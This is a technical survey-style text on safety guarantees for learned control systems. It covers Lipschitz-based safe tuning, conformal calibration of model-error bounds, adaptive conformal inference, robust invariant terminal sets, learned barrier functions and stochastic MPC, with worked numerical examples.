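Some real dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose a model predicts the motion of a ball 0.01 seconds ahead, and the ball is falling towards a floor at 5 metres per second. If it starts 4.9 centimetres above the floor, it bounces during the step and ends up moving upwards at about 4 metres per second. If it starts at 5.1 centimetres, it is still falling at about 5 metres per second. A 2-millimetre difference in starting height therefore changes the next velocity by about 9 metres per second. The velocity changes by about the same amount however close the two heights are, as long as one is above the 5-centimetre threshold and the other below it, so the ratio of velocity change to height difference has no upper limit.

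Friction can have the same effect. Suppose a one-kilogram block starts to slide only when the push on it exceeds 10 newtons, and friction then falls to 8 newtons. A push of 9.99 newtons leaves the block at rest, while a push of 10.01 newtons accelerates it to 0.2 metres per second in a tenth of a second.

More training does not remove the problem. Standard neural networks are continuous functions, and a continuous function that approximates a jump must be wrong by at least half the jump somewhere nearby. For the ball, that is an error of about 4.5 metres per second. The estimators do not reliably detect the jump either, because a jump between two samples looks like a steep but finite slope. If no two samples lie close together on opposite sides of the contact, the estimate may look ordinary.

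A designer can get around this by keeping contact out of the domain, as Knuth and colleagues do by treating obstacles as forbidden. Another option is to use a separate constant for each mode, such as flight and contact, and to extend errors only from samples in the same mode. This requires knowing where the boundary between modes lies, and near it the plan must allow for both. A third option is to include the whole jump in the disturbance set, which requires a bound on the jump's size but not on its slope. For the ball, this would mean planning for a disturbance of 9 metres per second.

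### A premise that engineers can judge

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and relate to what they already know. They think a Lipschitz bound meets this standard better than an RKHS norm bound does, because it is simply a limit on how sensitive one quantity is to another. LoSBO, their tuning algorithm, uses this bound and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring performance y at a setting a, it adds another setting a′ to the safe set if

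y − E − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ the safety threshold.

The real performance at a is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L‖a − a′‖ on the way to a′. So if the algorithm starts with safe settings, every later setting is safe. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process, but only to decide which safe setting to try next. An engineer can therefore change the kernel or the factor β during operation without affecting safety. On several classes of synthetic functions, LoSBO outperformed a version of SafeOpt that uses the theoretically valid β. Fiedler and colleagues do not prove that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect that in some cases it does not. They also note that the safety proof works with a more general limit on the rate of change, which allows functions that are infinitely steep at a point but not functions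 that jump.

Baumann and colleagues write that one can approximate the Lipschitz constant L from data. Fiedler and colleagues reject this for systems that must never fail, because estimating L requires trials, and those trials must already be safe. In their extended abstract for control engineers, they suggest using physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation instead, and leave practitioners to judge each case.

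Performance often changes slowly around settings that work and quickly near instability, so safe trials tend to give too small a Lipschitz constant. In the running example, suppose an engineer tunes the gain k in u = −kx and measures cost as the sum of x² over a long run from x = 1. The real system follows x⁺ = (1.3 − k)x, so the cost is 1/(1 − (1.3 − k)²), and the system is unstable if k is below 0.3. Between k = 0.8 and k = 1.3, the cost varies only from 1.33 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1.78 in magnitude. Using that value as L, the engineer would calculate that the cost at k = 0.2 is at most 2.4 and accept that gain under a cost limit of 5, even though it makes x grow by 10 per cent at every step.

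Physical knowledge can give a tighter bound. Suppose the engineer knows that the real coefficient in the running example is between 1.1 and 1.3. The model's coefficient is 1.2, so the slope of the model error is at most 0.1. The same reasoning works for a neural network if its slope is bounded from both sides. For example, if the network's slope always lies between 1.15 and 1.25, the slope of the model error is at most 0.15, compared with 2.5 from adding the two constants. With several inputs, the engineer needs lower and upper limits on the slope of each part of the next state with respect to each input, for both the real machine and the network. An engineer may know these limits for mass or drag, but is less likely to know them for effects that were too complicated to model by hand.

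## Calibrating an error bound on held-out data

*Conformal prediction* calculates an error bound from a model's errors on data kept out of training. It works with any model, including uninterpretable neural networks, and requires no Lipschitz constant, RKHS norm or other knowledge of how the error behaves between samples. The guarantee is weaker than a bound over a whole domain, because it applies only to the next case drawn in the same way as the held-out data.

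### The method and its guarantee

The basic version, *split* conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Fit the model on one part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Apply it to n other cases, the *calibration set*, and give each case a *score* that measures how wrong the model was, such as the size of its error.
3. Choose α, the acceptable probability of a *miss*, which is a new case whose score exceeds the bound.
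4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the bound, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest score.

The bound relies on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any position in the combined ranking of n + 1 scores, as Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

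This claim is probabilistic and leaves some states uncovered. In the spike example of the previous section, the spike occupied 1 per cent of the range. If cases are single states drawn evenly from that range, a bound with α = 0.05 can fail to cover the spike and still be valid.

The probability is also an average over calibration sets. If an engineer uses 999 calibration cases and α = 0.001, the bound is the largest score, and on average one new case in a thousand exceeds it. But about 37 per cent of calibration sets give a bound that new cases exceed more often than that, and the engineer can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

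### How many cases a bound needs

If k is larger than n, no recorded score is high enough and the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, which means at least 999 cases for α = 0.001 and 999,999 for α = 0.000001. If each case is a ten-minute run of a machine, collecting them takes about a week for the first target and about 19 years for the second.

An engineer who wants confidence in one particular calibration set needs more. With independent cases and the largest score as the bound, it takes 2,995 cases to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is at most 0.001. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a more general formula. For confidence 1 − δ, they replace α with

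ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

which must be positive. This works well for moderate values of α but is wasteful for small ones. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 1.5 million cases.

### A claim about a run needs whole runs

Calibrating on single steps does not support a claim about a whole run, because successive steps of one run depend on each other and so are not independent draws. A bound that holds for most steps may also fail at some step in every run.

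Suppose each run in the running example starts at x = 5 and lasts 20 steps, and the controller applies u = −0.8x. The real state halves at every step, so the model error is 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Calibrating on single steps with α = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.25. This bound covers 95 per cent of steps, but the error exceeds it on the first step of every run.

The remedy is to treat each run as one case and score it by its largest error. If the bound is valid, the error stays below it throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α. When a filter uses this bound as its disturbance limit, the worst-case proofs in the earlier sections apply to every run in which the error stays below the bound. This guarantee covers only runs that have the same length and the same distribution of starting states as the recorded ones. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual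 Calibration* (2026), which concerns adaptive cruise control, lists what must stay fixed: the filter, the horizon, the way runs start and the rule for ending them.

### Why feedback breaks the premise

Keeping the filter fixed is difficult because calibration sets the filter's margin. A new margin changes which actions the filter allows, and so changes the states the system visits and the errors that occur there.

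In the running example, suppose the controller always pushes the state as high as the filter allows. With a margin of r, the filter holds the prediction at 10 − r. The real state then follows x⁺ = 10 − r + 0.1x and settles at (10 − r)/0.9, so the largest error in a long run is (10 − r)/9.

An engineer starts with a cautious margin of 2. In every run, the state settles at 8.89 and the largest error is 0.889, so calibration gives a bound of 0.889, which is correct for this filter. When the engineer adopts 0.889 as the new margin, the filter changes and the state rises to 10.12. The error there is 1.012, so every run exceeds both the error bound and the state limit.

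Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' 2026 paper has a more extreme example. The state x must stay at or above zero. In the model, x changes at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction of the control's effect wrong. The calibration runs all use the constant action −0.3, under which x only grows, so every run is safe. With α = 0.1 and runs of two time units, the calibrated margin is 1.34. The filter then applies positive actions, which raise x in the model but lower it in reality, and every run becomes unsafe.

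The engineer can avoid the problem by choosing the margin before collecting the data. In the running example, a margin of 1.1 would pass, because the state settles at 9.89 and the error reaches only 0.989. If the error stays within a fixed margin in 2,995 independent runs, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it will exceed that margin in at most one run in a thousand. If the margin fails, the engineer has to choose another and collect new runs, and each further attempt adds to the chance of accepting a bad margin. The engineer also has to do the test runs before there is any evidence that the filter is safe. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 try to reuse data from an old filter or controller to support a new one.

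### Calibrating region by region

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, plan a car's motion among pedestrians who react to the car. The error here is the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and real positions. They divide the possible inputs, which include the car's planned speeds, into regions and calibrate an error bound separately in each one.

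Within a region, a new driving policy may still favour different inputs from the old one. Wang and colleagues assume that the error distribution changes gradually with the input, as measured by *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability of any one event under two distributions. If this distance grows by at most L_R per unit change in input and the region has diameter Δ, a change of policy can shift the region's error distribution by at most L_R·Δ. They therefore calibrate at the level 1 − α + L_R·Δ instead of 1 − α. With α = 0.15 and a possible shift of 0.05, the bound is the 90 per cent quantile of the region's scores instead of the 85 per cent.

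The experiments used 200,000 calibration samples. With L_R = 0, which ignores the shift, about 3.5 per cent of simulated runs ended in a collision. Raising L_R reduced this to 0.3 per cent. With a linear model of the car, the region-wise controller succeeded in 99.5 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with 92.5 to 97 per cent for a controller based on adaptive conformal inference (explained below). With a nonlinear model, both controllers succeeded in every run, but the region-wise controller drove faster. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results, because it allows a 15 per cent chance of a miss at each predicted step.

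The assumption about gradual change suits pedestrians, whose behaviour is partly random, better than it suits a deterministic model error. In the running example, the error is exactly 0.5 at x = 5 and exactly 0.501 at x = 5.01. Each error distribution puts all its probability on a single value, and the two values differ, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, however close the states are. No finite L_R therefore exists. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make L_R about 0.4. With α = 0.15, each region would then have to be narrower than 0.38, and covering the range from −10 to 10 would take more than 50 regions, each with its own calibration data. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of samples did in the previous section.

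### Updating the margin in rounds

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, accept that each new margin changes the errors and put a limit on the change. They work in rounds. In each round they collect runs with the present margin r_j and calculate a conformal bound q_j. The next margin r must satisfy

r ≥ q_j + κ|r − r_j|,

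where κ limits how much the largest error in a run can change per unit change of margin. The extra term comes from *adversarially robust* conformal prediction, which enlarges a bound to cover any change in the scores up to a known size.

In the running example, the largest error is (10 − r)/9, so κ is 1/9. With a starting margin of 2 and a calibrated bound of 0.889, the smallest margin that satisfies the inequality is 1, because 0.889 + (2 − 1)/9 = 1. The state then approaches 10 without crossing it.

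κ is hard to determine. Here it follows from the slope of the model error, 0.1, which an engineer would have to establish by other means. In general, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive κ from Lipschitz constants of the real dynamics and of the planner's response to the margin, and the resulting value grows exponentially with the length of the run. They suggest estimating part of κ from data, which brings back the problems of the previous section. Their closed-form update requires κ < 1, and their proof that the margins converge requires κ < 1/3. The 2025 method also requires a safe initial margin.

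They tested it on a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round and a target of keeping 90 per cent of runs within the bound. The margin settled near 0.78 and the share of runs within the bound stayed on target. When they recalibrated without the extra term, that share fell almost to zero in the early rounds. In a second test, a drone flew among five others with κ = 0.6, which is too large for the convergence proof to apply. The margin still shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. Every method they compared avoided all collisions in this test. They attribute this to the other drones having learned to avoid collisions themselves.

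Their 2026 paper applies the same update to errors in a learned dynamics model, with a barrier-function filter. In a maze with 17 obstacles, they used 200 calibration runs per round and κ = 0.3. The error bound held in 99.8 per cent of runs, above the target of 90 per cent. It held in 87.2 per cent when they recalibrated without the extra term, and in 66.8 per cent when they calibrated only once. All three filters kept every run safe, so the test shows that the correction repairs the error bound, but it doesn't show that safety depended on the correction. Part of the excess over the target comes from the small calibration set. With δ = 0.05, the formula for ᾱ selects the 198th of 200 scores, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would select the 181st.

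The 95 per cent confidence level applies to each round separately. Over the 20 rounds of the maze test, the union bound gives no assurance that every round's error bound was valid, because the 5 per cent failure probabilities allowed in each round add up to 100 per cent.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, adjust the policy, the rule that selects actions, instead of an error bound. They start with a safe reference policy π₀ and a new policy π that performs better but may be unsafe. Both assign probabilities to actions. The deployed policy gives each action a probability proportional to

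min(π(a), β·π₀(a)),

so no action can become much more likely than it was under the safe policy. A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy.

To choose β, the method reweights the recorded losses from earlier policies by how likely the candidate policy is to take the same actions. It also adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B. It raises β from its safest value and stops before the estimated average loss exceeds α. The theorem limits the expected loss to α + max(α, B − α)·ε, where ε measures how much the choice of β depends on any single data point. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145.

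This method needs no Lipschitz constant for the environment, but it does need a reference policy whose risk is already acceptable, known action probabilities, and a stable distribution of the situations in which the policy acts. The last two requirements are hard for a predictive filter to meet. A deterministic filter would have to be randomized before the method could apply. The filter's actions also affect which states come next, so the natural unit is again a whole run, and the probability ratios of successive steps multiply. A ratio of 1.01 at each step becomes about 21,000 over a thousand steps.

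In one test, a language model designed sequences that had to meet a feasibility rule. Without control, over 80 per cent of its proposals became infeasible, while the method held the rate near the chosen level. In three tests where a learner selected its own training data, the method kept violations at the target of 20 per cent and still reduced prediction error. Prinster and colleagues did not test the method on a physical controller. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out that the guarantee holds only on average and only for exact weights, which take too much computation to obtain. They prove a high-probability version, but only in the limit of unlimited data.

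| Method | Premise that replaces a fixed filter | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Region-wise calibration (Wang and colleagues) | Known limit on how fast the error distribution changes within a region | Each predicted step |
| Updates in rounds (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | Known limit on how much a new margin changes the errors | One run in the next round |
| Conformal policy control (Prinster and colleagues) | Safe reference policy, known action probabilities, stable situations | Expected loss in the next round |

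### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès drop exchangeability altogether. Their method, *adaptive conformal inference*, adjusts the bound after every step. It replaces the fixed α with a working value α_t, which it updates by

α_t₊₁ = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. A miss lowers α_t and so raises the next bound, while each success lets the bound shrink a little. If α_t starts at α, then over any T steps

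|average misses − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ).

With α = 0.1, λ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so between 8.1 and 11.9 per cent of steps are misses. This holds for any sequence of errors, even one that an adversary chooses. The proof works because α_t cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. When α_t is below 0, the bound is infinite, so no miss can occur and α_t rises. When it is above 1, every step counts as a miss, so α_t falls. Too many or too few misses would push α_t far outside this range.

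A large λ makes the bound fluctuate, while a small one weakens the guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used λ = 0.005 to predict stock-market volatility, and their method stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis. Over 1,000 steps, however, the guarantee for that λ has a slack of 0.181, which is larger than α.

The theorem's main weakness for a safety filter is that it limits the share of misses but not their timing or size. With λ = 0.05, α_t climbs from 0.1 to 1 after 180 steps without a miss, and the next 23 steps can then all be misses. An error slightly above the bound counts the same as one large enough to push the system out of its safe region. Wang and colleagues add that the bound adjusts only after errors occur, which may be too late when conditions change suddenly.

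If α_t is 0.1, three misses in a row make the bound infinite for the next seven steps. A predictive filter cannot find a plan that allows for unlimited error, so it needs a backup controller for those steps.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, build this switch into a filter that tracks errors in a learned safety value. The value is computed from a neural network's encoding of camera images. In a simulated driving task with α = 0.1, the safety value was below its limit for about 20 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 140 for a filter with a fixed threshold. These counts are based on the learned value, not on collisions. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" and do not certify that the backup policy is safe.

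## Checking that the terminal set is invariant for the real system

A predictive filter makes every plan end in a terminal set because a finite plan guarantees nothing after its last step. The guarantee can fail if that set is invariant for the model but not for the real system. Suppose the actuator in the running example can deliver only |u| ≤ 2.5. In the model, full correction takes the state from 10 to 12 − 2.5 = 9.5, so the whole interval from −10 to 10 is invariant. In the real system, the same correction takes the state from 10 to 10.5. The real system can stay within an interval from −c to c only if 0.3c ≤ 2.5, so c can be at most 8.33. A plan that ends at 9 is valid in the model, but from there the real system drifts past its limit even under full correction.

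### How much disturbance a set can withstand

A set is *robust control invariant* if every state in it has a permitted action that keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance. *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (Kiani and Lagoa, 2025) uses this definition. The same action must work for every disturbance because the controller chooses it before knowing the disturbance.

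In the running example, again with |u| ≤ 4, the terminal set is the interval from −c to c and disturbances have size at most w̄. The hardest state to keep inside is x = c, where full correction (u = −4) and the worst disturbance give a next state of 1.2c − 4 + w̄. This must not exceed c, so c ≤ 20 − 5w̄. Disturbances in both directions spread the possible next states over a width of 2w̄ whatever the action, so the interval must be at least that wide, which means c ≥ w̄.

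| Disturbance bound w̄ | Smallest c | Largest c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 (the state limit) |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 3.5 | none | none |

Above w̄ = 2, the largest set shrinks steadily until it reaches 3.33 on each side at w̄ = 10/3, and then it disappears. An auditor who checked only the first inequality would accept sets until w̄ reached 4. At w̄ = 3.5, for example, that inequality allows c = 2.5, but a single disturbance can move the state from 0 to 3.5, which is outside the set.

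A model-error bound that applies only near the set can give a terminal set when a global bound gives none. Suppose the real system also experiences gusts of up to 2.5. Adding the largest model error, 1, gives w̄ = 3.5, and no set exists. But the model error is only 0.1|x|, so the condition at x = c is 0.2c + 0.1c + 2.5 ≤ 4, which holds up to c = 5. The designer must have established the 0.1|x| bound over the interval from −5 to 5.

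### Four constructions

The first construction uses a steady state, where the system can rest, and a linear controller that pulls nearby states back to it. With u = −0.7x in the running example, the next state is 0.5x + w. The interval from −c to c is invariant if 0.5c + w̄ ≤ c, so c must be at least 2w̄. The actuator limit requires 0.7c ≤ 4, so c can be at most 5.71. The steady state alone is invariant only if the disturbance there is zero. For linear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger note that the tube's own error set, with the tube's feedback, can serve as the terminal set. With w̄ = 1, this set is the interval from −2 to 2.

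The designer needs an error bound only for the states in the set and the actions that this controller takes there. For a nonlinear system, the bound must include the curvature that a linear approximation omits. If the running example had an extra term 0.05x², the smallest valid c for w̄ = 1 would rise from 2 to 2.76. The largest disturbance for which an invariant interval exists under this controller would fall from 2.86 to 1.25.

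The second construction uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step under the terminal controller. A *level set* contains all states where V is at most some value v. If V decreases under the model, every level set within the constraints is invariant for the model. Model error can cancel the decrease, especially near the resting point, where the decrease is small. For example, with V = x² and u = −0.7x, starting at x = 1, V falls from 1 to 0.25 under the model, but a disturbance of 1 raises it to 2.25.

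Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give a version of the condition that includes the disturbance: V may change by at most −α(‖x‖) + σ(‖w‖), where α and σ are increasing functions that start from zero. In the running example,

V(x⁺) = (0.5x + w)² ≤ 0.5V(x) + 2w².

With w̄ = 1, a level set is invariant if 0.5v + 2 ≤ v, which holds when v ≥ 4. The smallest such set is |x| ≤ 2, as before. The designer needs an error bound over the whole level set and a limit on how much an error of that size can raise V.

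A third option is a robust invariant *polytope*, a set with flat faces. For a linear system with a fixed controller, *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (2015) shows how to compute one from the disturbance set. Kiani and Lagoa instead start from data. They assume that the dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights, and that the noise never exceeds a known limit. They then look for a polytope that is invariant for every choice of weights compatible with the measurements.

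Suppose the engineer knows the running example has the form x⁺ = ax + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5, but not the value of a. A measurement at x = 5 with u = 0 gives 6.5, so a lies between 1.2 and 1.4. The interval from −c to c is then invariant for every possible a if 0.4c ≤ 3.5, or c ≤ 8.75. Applying u = −4 at x = 8, inside that set, gives 6.4. This narrows a to between 1.2375 and 1.3625 and raises the limit on c to about 9.66. If the real system contained a term outside the assumed form, neither calculation would be valid.

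Kiani and Lagoa's simulated system had two states and eight unknown weights. From 30 transitions, they obtained a region of possible weights with 667 corners. Listing the corners took about 1.3 seconds, and this time grows exponentially with the number of weights. Their theorem requires one action at each corner of the polytope of states that works for every possible set of weights. The printed algorithm applies a weaker test because it chooses the action separately for each set of weights. For example, if the data didn't determine whether a positive action raised or lowered x, there would be a suitable action for each case but none that worked for both, so an auditor should check the theorem's condition directly.

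Finally, an expert may supply a safe stop. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the designer already has a robustly invariant set and a backup controller. Their example is a simple controller that keeps a slow car near the centre of its lane. They acknowledge that such sets are difficult to find for general systems, but the safety of a set supplied this way need not depend on the learned model. For example, Wabersich and Zeilinger's hanging pendulum stays near the bottom when its motor is off, however badly the model predicts its motion. The expert still needs to know the real physics inside the set, and the filter still needs an error bound for the plan that leads there.

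### Learning a barrier function from sampled transitions

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) finds an invariant set without fitting a dynamics model. The method needs a Lipschitz constant L of the real system and a set of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.

1. Divide the permitted region into triangles whose corners are the sampled states.
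2. Define a function W that is linear on each triangle, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere. The safe set will be the states where W ≤ 0, the opposite sign convention from the barrier function h used earlier.
3. At every corner x of triangle i, require W(x⁺) − γᵢW(x) + bLcᵢ < 0 for at least one sampled action. Here γᵢ ≥ 0 is a number chosen for the triangle, b limits the slope of W, and cᵢ is the largest distance between the triangle's corners, including the difference between their actions.
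4. Reduce the violations of this condition until none remains, then adjust W and γᵢ to enlarge the safe set. Each stage solves a sequence of convex optimisation problems.

If W(x) ≤ 0, the condition makes W(x⁺) negative, so the next state is also safe. The term bLcᵢ extends this result from the corners to the rest of the triangle. If L is correct and the data are exact, the set is invariant, with no confidence level attached. The proof and the algorithm require all violations to be zero for success, but one lemma misprints this condition as requiring some violation to be positive.

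The benchmarks all had two states. A linear system without an input used 441 transitions, and a nonlinear one used 10,201. For the nonlinear system, the set was larger than the largest level set of a simple Lyapunov function. A linear system with an input used 21 actions at each of 441 states, or 9,261 transitions, and its set was almost as large as the largest possible one. Each optimisation step typically took between 1 and 110 seconds. Strong and colleagues also tested adaptive sampling on the first system, which concentrated points near the boundary but used 453 transitions, slightly more than the regular grid.

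The amount of data needed depends on how far the system can move the state inwards at the boundary. In the running example with |u| ≤ 4, the real system can move from 10 to 9. With W = |x| − 10, the slope bound is b = 1, and L = 1.3 if the action is constant between neighbouring samples. The condition then requires a spacing below 1/1.3 = 0.77, which takes 28 sampled states. With |u| ≤ 2.5 and c = 8, the inward movement is only 0.1, and the method needs more than 200 states. At c = 8.3 it needs more than 2,000. At the true limit of 8.33 there is no inward movement, so no amount of data is enough. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only sets whose boundary states move inwards, and that it may return an empty set.

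Strong and colleagues' condition has no term for measurement noise or outside disturbances. In the running example, gusts of up to 0.5 would halve both the inward movement at x = 10 and the permitted spacing. They consider it reasonable to assume that L is known because many methods estimate it from data, but such estimates are not certified upper bounds. The L values in their benchmarks agree with the systems' true equations, so the tests do not show how the method performs with an estimated L.

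### Verifying against the model or the system

Other methods train a barrier function first and verify it afterwards. If the verifier uses the learned model, even an exact proof covers only that model. In the example with |u| ≤ 2.5, a verifier would correctly prove that the interval from −10 to 10 is invariant for x⁺ = 1.2x + u. To apply the result to the machine, the designer must add an allowance for model error to the condition being verified. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) write in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the difference between a fitted model and the real system remains hard to quantify.

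Zhao, He and Liu (2022) include such an allowance in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*. They fit a Gaussian process to noise-free transitions and check, at each state on a grid, that some action is safe even at the unfavourable end of the error interval. An extra margin covers the states between grid points. They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every real state has a safe action. The proof assumes known Lipschitz constants and a valid scaling factor β. It also assumes that at every state some action can increase the rate at which the robot moves away from danger, which they suggest checking by sampling. Their lemma gives the probability that the interval holds at each point separately, but the conclusion needs it to hold everywhere at once, so an auditor should check that the chosen β ensures this.

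Verifying invariance directly on the real system avoids the fitted model but needs much more data. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tests a given barrier function on random samples, and the number of samples required still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method divides the region into q segments. If each segment has confidence 1 − θ, the overall confidence is (1 − θ)^q, so 100 segments at 99 per cent each give an overall confidence of 37 per cent. The paper does not cover how to estimate Lipschitz constants.

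Samari and colleagues point out that grid methods require starting the system at every chosen state, so they mainly suit simulators. A certificate obtained in a simulator applies only to that simulator, so the designer still has to bound the difference between the simulator and the real system.

Knowing the system's structure can greatly reduce the data needed. A system is *monotone* if its trajectories preserve order. In the running example, this means that a larger state always leads to a larger next state under the same action. With u = −4, the real system goes from 0 to −4 and from 10 to 9, so every state between 0 and 10 goes to a state between −4 and 9. Two more measurements, with u = 4 at 0 and −10, cover the states between −10 and 0. These four transitions prove that the interval from −10 to 10 is invariant, without a Lipschitz constant. The engineer must know that the system is monotone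 throughout the interval, because monotonicity rules out narrow spikes in the model error like those described earlier.

### A steady state that has moved

A terminal set built around the model's resting point may be in the wrong place. A one-kilogram drone that picks up a 100-gram package needs 10 per cent more thrust to hover, so the old hover command makes it sink. Feedback limits how far it sinks but may not bring it back to the original point.

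Suppose the designer of the running example uses u = −0.7x and a terminal set from −0.5 to 0.5, which is large enough to be invariant under a local error bound of 0.2. If a constant push of 0.5 then acts on the real system, it follows x⁺ = 0.6x + 0.5 and settles at 1.25, outside the set. A terminal set from −5 to 5 would still be invariant, because the system would move from 5 to 3.5 using an action of −3.5.

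*Offset-free* MPC deliberately moves the resting point by estimating a persistent disturbance and continually adjusting its target to cancel it. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) points out that standard offset-free MPC cannot specify its equilibrium or a candidate Lyapunov function until the system has settled. A terminal set computed in advance around a fixed point may therefore not match where the system comes to rest.

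An auditor can run the terminal controller on the machine near the assumed resting point and record where the state settles and what average action holds it there. The auditor needs to repeat the test with every permitted load, and again whenever the model is refitted or the target changes.

### A safe stop that depends on an unmodelled part

A safe stop often relies on components that the controller does not normally use, such as emergency brakes, a clamp or a backup battery. Data from normal operation may contain few or no examples of them working. Switching off the motor is safe for a hanging pendulum, but a robot arm without power falls unless its brakes hold. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in about 25 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.8, and in about 51 metres if rain halves that coefficient.

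Suppose the running example has a clamp that holds the state still, and an expert declares every state with |x| ≤ 5 safe because the clamp can engage there. But the clamp takes three steps to close, during which the actuator is off. From x = 5, the real system moves to 6.5, 8.45 and 10.99, exceeding its limit before the clamp holds. Adding the delay to the model is not enough to catch this, because the model predicts 6, 7.2 and 8.64, which are all within the limit. The designer must also include the disturbance bound of 1. The worst case is then 7, 9.4 and 12.28, which correctly rules out x = 5 as a safe state for engaging the clamp.

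## Stochastic MPC when disturbances have a known distribution

The tubes described so far leave room for the worst disturbance in a set, even if it almost never occurs. *Stochastic MPC* leaves room only for reasonably likely disturbances, so it can plan closer to the constraints. But the designer must know how often disturbances of each size occur and accept that the system will sometimes violate a constraint.

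### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* is a limit that must hold with at least a stated probability. In the running example, it might be

Pr(x ≤ 10) ≥ 0.95 at every step.

This limit applies to each step. If violations at different steps were independent, a system that just met the limit would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without one. Under feedback, violations tend to cluster, so a run without violations is somewhat more likely but still rare.

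A whole-run constraint is much stricter than a per-step one. One way to meet it is to divide the permitted risk among the steps. If each of 100 steps has at most a 0.05 per cent chance of a violation, the union bound gives at least a 95 per cent chance of a run with no violations. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) instead tightens the constraints using a region that contains the entire error trajectory with the required probability. Most of the schemes below guarantee only the per-step form, so an auditor should check which form a safety case needs.

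### The usual premises and the margin they give

A stochastic guarantee usually depends on four premises about the disturbance w:

- Successive disturbances are independent.
- Their mean is zero.
- The designer knows their distribution, or at least their covariance (for a single variable, the variance).
- The designer knows whether their *support*, the range of possible values, is bounded. A normal distribution has unbounded support, because arbitrarily large values are possible, though rare.

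Suppose the model in the running example is exact and w is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. With the feedback gain of 0.7, the deviation from the plan again follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Its variance s² converges to the solution of s² = 0.25s² + 0.25, which is 1/3, so s = 0.577. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5 per cent of the time. Meeting the limit with 95 per cent probability therefore requires a margin of 1.645 × 0.577 = 0.95, and the plan can go up to 9.05. The worst-case tube for |w| ≤ 1 allowed only 8.

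This margin is only as accurate as the assumed standard deviation of the noise. If the true value is 1.0, the deviation settles to a standard deviation of 1.155 and exceeds the margin about 21 per cent of the time.

A designer who knows the variance but not the shape of the distribution can use Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution, the chance of being more than c standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/c². For 95 per cent, c is 4.47 and the margin grows to 2.58, which is more than the worst-case tube needed. Requiring a 95 per cent chance of completing a 100-step run without a constraint violation also increases the margin. Even with normal noise, the union bound raises it from 0.95 to 1.90.

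### Why unbounded noise breaks the shifted-plan proof

The shifted-plan proof for tube MPC requires disturbances to lie in a bounded set W, but normally distributed noise is unbounded. At every step, the state has some chance of landing where the planning problem has no solution, and over a long enough run this becomes almost certain.

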